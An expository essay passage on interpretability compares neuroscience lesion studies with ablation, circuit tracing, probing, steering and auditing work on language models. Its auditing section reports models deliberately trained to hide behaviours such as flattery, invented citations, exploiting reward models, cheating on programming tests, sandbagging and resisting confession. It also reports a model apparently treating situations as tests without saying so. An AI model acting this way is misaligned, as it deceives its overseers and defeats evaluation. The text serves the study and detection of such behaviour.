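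To find out why, the researchers turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better mapped. An area called HVC controls the song's timing and receives excitation from a smaller area called Nif. The researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, which sang much as before when they resumed singing two days later. They injected muscimol into Nif in five other birds, which typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song was variable and unstructured, like a young bird's babbling or the song of an adult without HVC. The same dose had no effect when injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

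The researchers then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's activity fell immediately and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and by the third HVC's activity during song had also recovered. The timing of that activity recovered mostly overnight, when the birds were not singing, so practice is an unlikely explanation.

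Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC's neurons adjusted to the missing input. Suppose that the neurons form a chain in which each needs an input of 10 to fire and receives 8 from the neuron before it and 4 from Nif. Without Nif, the input is 8 and the chain stops. If each neuron then lowers its threshold to 7, the chain works again without a replacement for Nif, because the order of firing was stored in HVC all along. A simulation of such a chain predicted that songs would at first run slowly and break off early, and both happened in the birds. Other mechanisms could also have contributed.

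The researchers call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song but is probably instructive when a young bird learns to imitate a tutor. A catalogue entry that reads "necessary for song" would not distinguish between these roles.

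*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that recovery alone does not prove that an area was permissive, because another area may have taken over its work. The songbird result is persuasive because Otchy and colleagues also recorded from the area downstream, which experimenters rarely do. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, silencing tissue beyond an area's border can exaggerate the area's importance, and leaving part of the area active can hide it.

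### Two halves of a mouse's motor cortex

The opposite mistake is to dismiss an area because silencing it has little effect. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied a region at the front of the mouse brain whose activity predicts a planned movement. When they silenced the left or right half of the region, this activity returned soon afterwards, but it did not return when they silenced both halves. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two sides of the brain, and found that each half could maintain its activity alone.

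Each half can therefore store the plan and restore it in the other. If a researcher had silenced each half separately and added the two small effects, the total would have suggested that the plan hardly depends on this region. *Methods matter* describes a similar pair in the circuit for eye movements. Permanent loss of either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus causes only a temporary problem, but loss of both causes a lasting one.

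Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, found that the two halves of the frontal cortex do not back each other up in every mouse. Their mice felt a pole with their right whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right to report its position. The researchers recorded from both halves while silencing one. In some mice, each half kept its information about the coming choice when the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left half removed the information from the right half, while silencing the right hardly affected the left. These mice were also worse at recovering the plan afterwards.

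The neurons' tuning to the choice would not have shown which half drove the other. Across all the mice, about 42% of the neurons sampled in each half distinguished the two kinds of trial, and the signal for the choice was similarly strong on both sides. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right half drove the left instead. A catalogue entry for either half would therefore have to depend on the animal and its training.

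Driving neurons artificially can also give results that their tuning would not predict. In one experiment, researchers biased the choices of mice by using light to activate neurons in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. Most of the effect came from neurons that had shown no activity related to the task. Stimulation shows what a neuron can make the animal do, which may differ from what it normally contributes to behavior.

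### Are sharply tuned units more important?

In artificial networks, researchers can remove every unit in turn and compare the damage with the unit's tuning. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this for networks that classify images. They measured how selective each unit is for one class of image as

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

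where μ₁ is the unit's average activity on its favourite class and μ₂ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of one design on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst, which suggests that good networks rely less on any single unit.

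Removing units one at a time can't show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, and if several units do the same job, it understates the importance of all of them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) therefore added the selectivity score to the training objective, so they could raise or lower selectivity across the whole network. Reducing selectivity raised one network's accuracy by more than 2%. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and cutting it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

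These results are evidence against labels that name a single class of image. They are weaker evidence against other labels, because a unit that detects fur would help to recognise many animals and still get a low score for class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite work in which removing units tuned to the orientation of edges did more damage than removing less tuned ones. In another study they cite, removing a class-selective unit reduced accuracy on some classes but raised it on others, so the damage might not show in overall accuracy.

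Studies of language models also disagree. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish two senses of a word, such as "match". In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing matched groups of other neurons. In GPT-2, removing the neurons chosen for one sense raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.55 on sentences that used that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences that used the other. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, however, removing the sense-distinguishing neurons changed the predictions only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as removing the matched groups.

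*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing "Agent" neurons, which respond to whoever performs an action, made small models worse at identifying agents but made larger ones better, by 14.4% in the largest. Neurons selective for time expressions mattered at every model size. Each model was trained only once, so the 14.4% could easily change, but the labels "Agent" and "time" are equally clear, and one could not have predicted from them that the effects would differ.

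Having a counterpart in another model may be a better sign of a neuron's importance. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) removed the 2,672 of a small model's 36,864 neurons that had a close match in GPT-2. This harmed text prediction far more than removing the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers.

### Labels based on effects

Researchers can also choose neurons by their estimated effect and ignore what activates them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated the effect of giving a neuron its activity from the other problem as

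effect ≈ (a′ − a) × g

where a and a′ are the neuron's activations on the two problems, and g is how fast the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activity. If the activation would rise from 2 to 5 and g is −0.1, the preference should fall by 0.3. The estimate assumes that g stays constant over the whole change, but it is quick enough to cover every neuron at once.

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks from four broad domains (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning). For each task, they found the top 0.1% of neurons and replaced their activity while the model did the other tasks. Averaged over six large models, accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Replacing the activity of neurons chosen for language tasks lowered accuracy in the other domains by less than 0.5%.

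A neuron's effect on one task therefore helped predict its effect on another, as a useful catalogue entry should. Some tasks within a domain were very similar, such as arithmetic in two formats, which made some of these predictions easy. The domains were also much broader than a typical neuron label.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, compared two ways of grouping units in a network that classifies images. They grouped units either by activity or by contribution, which combines what excites a unit with how it affects the output. Grouping by contribution let them abolish recognition of a chosen class by removing fewer units. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the units in a layer greatly reduced accuracy while leaving other classes largely intact. A highly active unit may make the network's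 answer less likely, which a list of activations would not show.

### Repair inside a language model

Language models have backups too. The attention part of each layer has several heads. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as the one about John and Mary, and found heads that copy the right name to the end. When the researchers switched those heads off, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead.

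Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda showed in 2024 that such self-repair is common in ordinary text and across several families of models. If a head adds 2 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up the other 1.5. In their experiments the repair was usually incomplete, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes more than offset the loss.

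Some of the repair is a side effect of rescaling. Before producing its output, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so if removing a head reduces that size from 10 to 8, everything left in the stream counts for 25% more. Rushing and Nanda found that this effect could restore up to about 30% of what a head had directly contributed. In other cases, a few later neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output have nothing to cancel once the head is gone. HVC took days to recover from the loss of Nif, but a language model compensates within the same calculation, without changing any weights. Hu and colleagues note that the result of an intervention reflects both the targeted part and the response of everything else.

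The effect of removing a single neuron can be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed neurons one at a time from a model with 250,880 of them and measured the change in the model's loss on its own reasoning text. The median effect was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding alone could produce. The experimenters then removed 50 groups of 100 neurons. In every group, the individual effects added up to a lower loss, but removing the whole group raised the loss in 90% of cases. The sums may consist mostly of rounding error, so they are weak evidence about how neurons interact. Either way, the single-neuron tests could not be used to predict the effect of removing 100 neurons together in this model.

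A single weight, however, can be vital. In 2024 Mengxia Yu and colleagues set one weight in the seven-billion-parameter Llama model to zero. Perplexity rose about a thousandfold, and the model's answers on standard tests became no better than guesses. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights had comparatively little effect. The vital weight helps produce one very large activation, which persists through the later layers whatever the text is about. Without that weight, the model puts far too much probability on common words such as "the".

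An inventory should record this weight, since anyone who compresses the model needs to preserve it. But the weight matters no more for a question about France than for any other question, and it doesn't explain the answer to either. Similarly, disabling any one of 1,560 transistors in the 6502 stopped all three games, so these transistors were no more important to one game than to another and didn't explain any of them.

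### Tracing how units work together

Entries for single units don't show how the units combine to produce an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to draw the connections for one prompt at a time, and applied it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They called the diagrams attribution graphs.

They first trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of features that are mostly inactive on any given text. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one. For the prompt under study, the researchers then fixed the attention patterns and the scaling of the stream at the values they had in the real model. They also added an error term wherever the replacement's output differed from the original's. With all this fixed, the influence of one active feature on another is a simple product:

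influence = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

If a feature for Texas has an activity of 3 and connects with a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the Texas feature adds 1.5 to the Austin feature's input. The researchers discarded weak connections, grouped features with similar meanings and labelled the groups by hand.

For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for "capital" and "state" activate others that prepare the model to name a capital. These combine with the Texas features to activate features that promote "Austin", the model's answer. A direct connection also runs from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised association as well as the two-step route.

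If the middle step in the graph represents the state, replacing Texas with California should produce the capital of California. The researchers tested this on the real model by suppressing the Texas features and adding the California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a label on the Texas features, because the experiment tested how later parts of the model use them.

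The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They judged for themselves which cases were successful and published those. The graphs also have systematic gaps. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the model attended to that word. Error terms have no label, so any path through one is unexplained. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity may be the reason for an answer.

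Arora and colleagues avoided the error terms by tracing the model's own neurons. They repeated the study of cities, states and capitals in Llama 3.1 8B and found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state. To find these neurons, they treated the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers, which made every neuron's influence quick to calculate. When they then changed the activity of these neurons in the original model, its answer changed.

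They measured success on a simpler task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". One score was faithfulness, as defined earlier, calculated with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average activity. The other score, completeness, covers the reverse experiment:

completeness = (m(N without C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

As before, m is the margin in favour of the right answer, N is the network, C is the circuit, and m(∅) is the margin with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Despite the name, its completeness is 0, because nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

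Faithfulness and completeness together can reveal backups. Suppose a model has two interchangeable groups of neurons, and either one alone gives the full margin of 4. A circuit that contains only one group has a perfect faithfulness score of 4/4 = 1. But removing that circuit from the model leaves the other group, so its completeness score is also 4/4 = 1, the worst possible result. Researchers make a similar check when they silence one half of a mouse's motor cortex and then both halves.

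About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. However, the test sentences followed four fixed patterns and had only two possible answers. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the same units recur across examples of the same task. They traced circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models.

Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs were consistent but hardly specific to their task. Depending on the tracing method, parts that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits typically made up 78% or 89% of each example's circuit. But with one of the two methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Circuits made of neurons were far more specific, but the recurring neurons typically made up only about 4% of each example's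 circuit.

That figure partly reflects the size of the circuits, which contained the top 10% of all neurons, more than 20,000 per example. Many of these must contribute very little, and their ranking could easily change between examples. But smaller circuits of neurons also overlapped much less than circuits made of heads and MLPs. A graph of the Dallas prompt may therefore include many neurons that play no part in the answer about Oakland.

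The tracing method also made a large difference. For the same task and model, the neuron circuits from the two methods shared on average only 16% of the neurons that appeared in either. Still, on most tasks, removing the small core of recurring neurons did far more damage than removing the same number of other neurons at random.

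## Whether catalogues help with practical tasks on language models

If a catalogue helps people understand a language model, people who have it should do better at some task than people who don't. Researchers can test this without a correct list of features to check against. Such tests usefully supplement label scores, which Heap and colleagues found could be about as high for random networks as for trained ones.

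The comparison is fair only if the person without the catalogue uses the best ordinary method available. Suppose a mechanic with a parts catalogue finds the fault in 80 out of 100 broken cash registers. That is impressive if a mechanic without the catalogue finds 40, but not if the second mechanic finds 95 by typing in a few sums. For language models, the ordinary methods include prompting, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that computes

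score = w·x + b

from a model's activity x, using weights w that it learns from labelled examples. It reads the model's internal activity, but nobody has to know what any unit does.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether features help to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's safety training. Some of the harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for a harmless task, such as counting its words. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the classifiers had not seen in training.

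The researchers expected features to do best on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has thousands of weights and can learn accidental patterns in its training data. A classifier that uses only a few features, perhaps for danger or violence, should be less likely to do so.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, meaning it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. The best single feature could not properly separate even the training prompts. Classifiers with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

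Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. Suppose a model's activity is (3, 1) for a harmful prompt and (3, 0) for a harmless one, but the dictionary contains only the direction (1, 0). The autoencoder rewrites both as (3, 0), so no classifier can tell them apart. When the researchers trained linear probes on the rewritten activity instead of the original, performance hardly changed on familiar prompts but fell by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

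The classifiers' features were selected statistically, without using their labels, so the trial tested whether features are useful inputs to a detector, not whether people learn anything from their descriptions. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in reply that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a detector generalise better. Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that it should, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They still counted the result against the dictionaries, because the probe had found a useful direction that the dictionaries had not.

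A developer could use the probe to block nearly every harmful prompt in this test without learning how the model recognises harm, so the probe's success is not evidence of much understanding either.

Reading the labels did help the researchers find flaws in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could score well by detecting question marks. They removed this and similar flaws, which probably helped the linear probe too.

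*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of many datasets, found similar flaws using simple methods without an autoencoder. According to Smith and colleagues, one such method was to read the texts to which a linear probe gave the highest scores. The study also tried adding feature-based classifiers to a set of ordinary ones. The feature-based classifiers did best on some individual datasets, but no combination that included them consistently beat combinations of ordinary methods.

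Linear probes need labelled examples, though, and a catalogue might be more valuable when there are none. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for detecting harmful text from their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words that their outputs promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or for passages with similar meanings, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This result is more encouraging than DeepMind's because the choice of neurons relied on the catalogue's entries and used no labelled examples.

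### Steering a model

To steer a model with a feature, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with other ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. The concepts came from the labels in Neuronpedia's feature catalogue, so every concept had an entry.

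A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. Some of the test passages used an ambiguous word related to the concept, but in a sense that had nothing to do with it. The averages for some of the methods were:

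| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

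Features chosen by label scored 0.165 on average. An acceptable answer, meaning one with no zero ratings, scores at least 1, so these features produced an acceptable answer at most about one time in six. They were also far worse at detection than a classifier that only counts words.

The row for features that best fit the examples helps to explain why. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated passages with the concept from passages without it, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary often contained a good detector, but the researchers didn't find it by its label. Steering did not improve, so a feature that detects a concept need not make the model write about it. Wu and colleagues blame the poor results partly on automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

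Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by labelling features differently, using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A feature gets the label "baseball" if it is often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and tuned the steering strength for each. On several sites, steering with these features worked about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in AxBench, but less well than prompting.

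Better labels account for only part of the gain. The selected features also steered better than randomly chosen ones when both groups kept their old Neuronpedia labels, so discarding weak entries also helped. The result is therefore evidence that the best entries in a catalogue are accurate, but it is little evidence about the average entry.

Other researchers choose features by their effects. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* selected features according to how much amplifying them changes the model's predictions of the next word. This improved steering by 52.52% over the best earlier method of this kind. Among the selected features, those with clearer descriptions steered no better than the rest. This may be partly because the selected features all steer well, which leaves less variation for clarity to explain. An informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026)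 reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model also predict whether it will steer.

Feature steering's poorer performance than prompting matters more to an engineer than to somebody who wants an explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train models to follow prompts, and describe feature steering as "controlled damage". But getting a poem about baseball by asking for one doesn't show how the model wrote it. If amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" produces the same poem, that is evidence that the label describes the feature's effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap report that steering with neurons, which doesn't require training a second network, works about as well as steering with trained methods.

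### Looking for hidden behaviours

Detection and steering both start with a concept someone has already chosen. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to behave unusually and conceal it, and another group tries to discover the behaviour. A catalogue should be better suited to this task, because the auditors don't know what to look for.

In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues published in 2025, the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered this, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Sparse autoencoders were among the successful tools, but an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also worked well. Marks took this as a sign that tasks on which interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than expected.

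People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents that described it, and each pair used two different kinds of training against confessing.

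The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continues as plain text instead of as a chat assistant. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also used a second model to write varied prompts and used no information about the audited model's internal activity.

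The catalogue tool collected the most active features on 50 general questions and kept the places where those features shared a theme. It helped little with any of the four kinds of model, though it did make a difference for one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the features, which pointed it towards AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the prompt-writing tools succeeded in 15 runs.

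In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. Its active features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The auditing agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. The feature was a good clue, but the agent still had to think of the right hypothesis. A more capable agent might do so, since Sheshadri and colleagues used Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even at the time.

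No tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game in which auditors who could only interact with models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming, so tools that don't use a model's internal activity are not always enough.

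Later in 2026, an interpretability tool that wasn't a catalogue did outperform other methods in an automated audit of a deliberately misaligned model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic trained one copy of a model to describe an activity vector in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the vector from those sentences. Agents with these descriptions could succeed at the audit without seeing the misaligned model's training data. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

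The method describes the model's whole state at one point in a text without listing units. Training doesn't directly require the method's sentences to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

Shone and Dunlap provide better evidence for catalogues. They compared every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which is straightforward because fine-tuning does not add or rearrange neurons. Some of their test models had hidden triggers, some had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and some had picked up a trait from apparently unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find the trained behaviours, partly because fine-tuning reused neurons' existing functions, so descriptions of the original neurons were still informative. The comparison requires access to the original model.

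They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. These models score poorly on tests of that knowledge, but they would do so whether the knowledge was gone or merely suppressed. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to suppress it, and examining the neurons helped to show how, which the test scores alone could not do.

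All the trained behaviours in these games share a weakness as evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary a good deal with how researchers implant a behaviour, and that it is unclear whether a tool that finds implanted behaviours will find natural ones. Narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activity, which would make interpretability tools look better in these games than they are.

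### The dispute over the track record

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that more than a decade of work on neurons and circuits has produced almost no practical benefit. Besides DeepMind's result, they cite a method that highlights the parts of an image a network supposedly relies on. Its pictures barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. They also cite a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task, but their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

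They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this method start with a trait such as honesty and look for a corresponding pattern of activity across many neurons.

The head-to-head trials support part of this recommendation, but top-down methods also need to beat simple alternatives. In AxBench, the simple difference between average activities, which also starts from a known concept, beat catalogue features at both detection and steering. However, a technique from the original work on representation engineering was hardly better than features chosen by label at detection, scoring 0.712, and worse at steering, scoring 0.127. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty reduced the agent's success from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models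 often produced false confessions.

DeepMind's interpretability team drew a narrower conclusion from its results. It reduced its work on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team announced that it would focus on solving problems directly instead of fully reverse-engineering models. Smith and colleagues expect features to remain useful for investigating unexplained failures, where nobody yet knows what to train a probe to detect.

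The most common defence of catalogues is that they can reveal things developers didn't think to look for. This is reasonable, since a developer who has never thought of question marks won't collect examples in order to detect them. But catalogues need to be compared fairly with other methods for discovery as well as for detection, and in the auditing trials so far, simpler methods have often led to the same discoveries.

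Marks thinks that discovery accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability, and that more of it lies in cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, a model might give the answer it calculates to be true, or the answer it predicts people will believe. These are the same on every question that people can grade correctly, so labelled answers can't distinguish them, but reading the model's internal concepts might.

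Marks and colleagues had tried something similar with a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. Gender and profession were correlated in the training data, so the classifier relied partly on gender. The researchers inspected its features themselves, for example by reading the texts that activate them, and removed those that seemed related to gender. They did not need examples in which gender and profession were not correlated. This tests whether people can interpret features well enough to choose what to remove, but not whether ready-made labels are accurate. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it looked, but still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

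Simpler methods may not keep their advantage. Lindsey writes that recent models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading what they write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way. Developers will then have more reason to examine models' internal activity, but they may not need a catalogue for that. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes how Goodfire, which published the atlas of neurons, trained probes to detect models cheating on their tasks.

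## Arguments about what an explanation needs

A probe that detects when a model is cheating is useful even to someone who doesn't know how the model cheats. An explanation requires more, but scientists and philosophers disagree about what. Some of their views imply that a catalogue of a network's units is most of an explanation, while others imply that it distracts from finding one.

### Starting with behaviour

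David Marr thought that studying perception through neurons alone was like "trying to understand a bird's flight by studying only feathers". *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) develops this remark into an argument about the order in which neuroscientists should work.

Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can contribute to several behaviours. Brain tissue can also produce activity patterns that an animal never uses in its natural life, so researchers who look only at neurons can't tell which patterns matter. Silencing or activating neurons shows which cells a behaviour depends on, but not what steps produce it. Krakauer and colleagues complain that neuroscientists often cover this gap with verbs such as "underlies" or "mediates", which only restate the experimental result. They conclude that researchers should usually analyse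 a behaviour and break it into component processes before looking for the neurons responsible.

Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another do the same. Many researchers inferred that these cells let the monkey understand the other's intention. But the experiments did not separately test whether the monkey understood anything, so this inference went beyond the evidence.

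The recommended order worked for hearing in barn owls. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to neurons that fire only when both signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the neuron that fires is the one whose path from the left ear takes 100 microseconds longer than its path from the right. The position of the active neuron therefore indicates the direction of the sound. Later experiments largely confirmed this arrangement in owls. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have found it from anatomy and recordings alone.

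But gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Krakauer and colleagues take this as evidence that studying one circuit won't reveal a general principle. It is equally a reason not to rely on behaviour, because both animals did the same task and research on their brains revealed the difference. Behaviour can sometimes distinguish algorithms, though, since two methods that usually give the same answers may fail on different questions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, therefore recommend looking at unusual cases and patterns of failure.

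The basal ganglia are also a mixed case. Krakauer and colleagues point out that knowing a loss of dopamine causes the slow movements of Parkinson's disease doesn't explain why the movements are slow. Behavioural experiments suggested that patients lack an implicit motivation to move fast, because they weigh effort and accuracy abnormally. Later experiments found cells in the mouse striatum whose activity tracks the vigour of movement. But the two-pathway account of the basal ganglia came mainly from studies of anatomy, brain chemistry and neurons' electrical activity, and it correctly predicted that destroying the subthalamic nucleus would help monkeys with similar symptoms. Researchers had to know the symptoms to make that prediction, but they didn't need a theory of how patients weigh effort.

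In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020), György Buzsáki objects to letting behavioural concepts guide research on the brain. He argues that terms such as "memory" come from everyday psychology and that the brain may not be divided along the same lines. Such terms can also lead to circular explanations, he adds, such as that people remember because they have memory. A reply, *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, accepts that Buzsáki identified real shortcomings but rejects giving priority to the study of brain tissue.

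Researchers who agree to begin with behaviour must still choose which behaviour to study. Krakauer and colleagues want tasks that resemble an animal's natural life. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, replies that rats and humans adapt to so many surroundings that they may have no definable natural behaviour. He suggests studying which actions help animals survive and reproduce.

These objections weaken the claim that behaviour must always come first, but they do not weaken the claim that a list of neurons leaves out what the neurons are for. Krakauer does not think behaviour is enough either, and told the podcast host Jim Rutt that researchers who have identified an animal's successful actions would then like to know the mechanism that explains them.

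### Parts, activities and organisation

The philosopher Carl Craver holds that explaining a system's behaviour means describing that mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely accepted minimal definition of a mechanism, much the same as the one used so far. The definition requires parts, activities and organisation, and a bare list supplies only the parts.

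The argument for this view begins with explanations that clearly fail. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, give the example of explaining a sleeping pill's effect by its "dormitive virtue", which means only that it makes people sleep. Saying that the hippocampus stores memories because that is its function also just restates what it should explain. A better explanation would describe how the activities of the parts combine to produce the result.

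Some catalogue entries have the same fault. If researchers call a feature "refusal" because it is active when a model refuses, the label doesn't explain the refusals. A label that describes what a unit takes as input and what it adds to the rest of the network supplies an activity, and a connectome supplies some of the organisation. But a spatial arrangement alone, such as the encyclopedia's example of a jigsaw puzzle, is not a mechanism.

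Critics reply that scientists often explain things without describing a mechanism. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure p and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant, without referring to molecules. Yet it helps to explain why a balloon can pop when somebody warms it with a hair dryer, since warming a gas from 300 to 330 kelvin at constant pressure increases its volume by a tenth.

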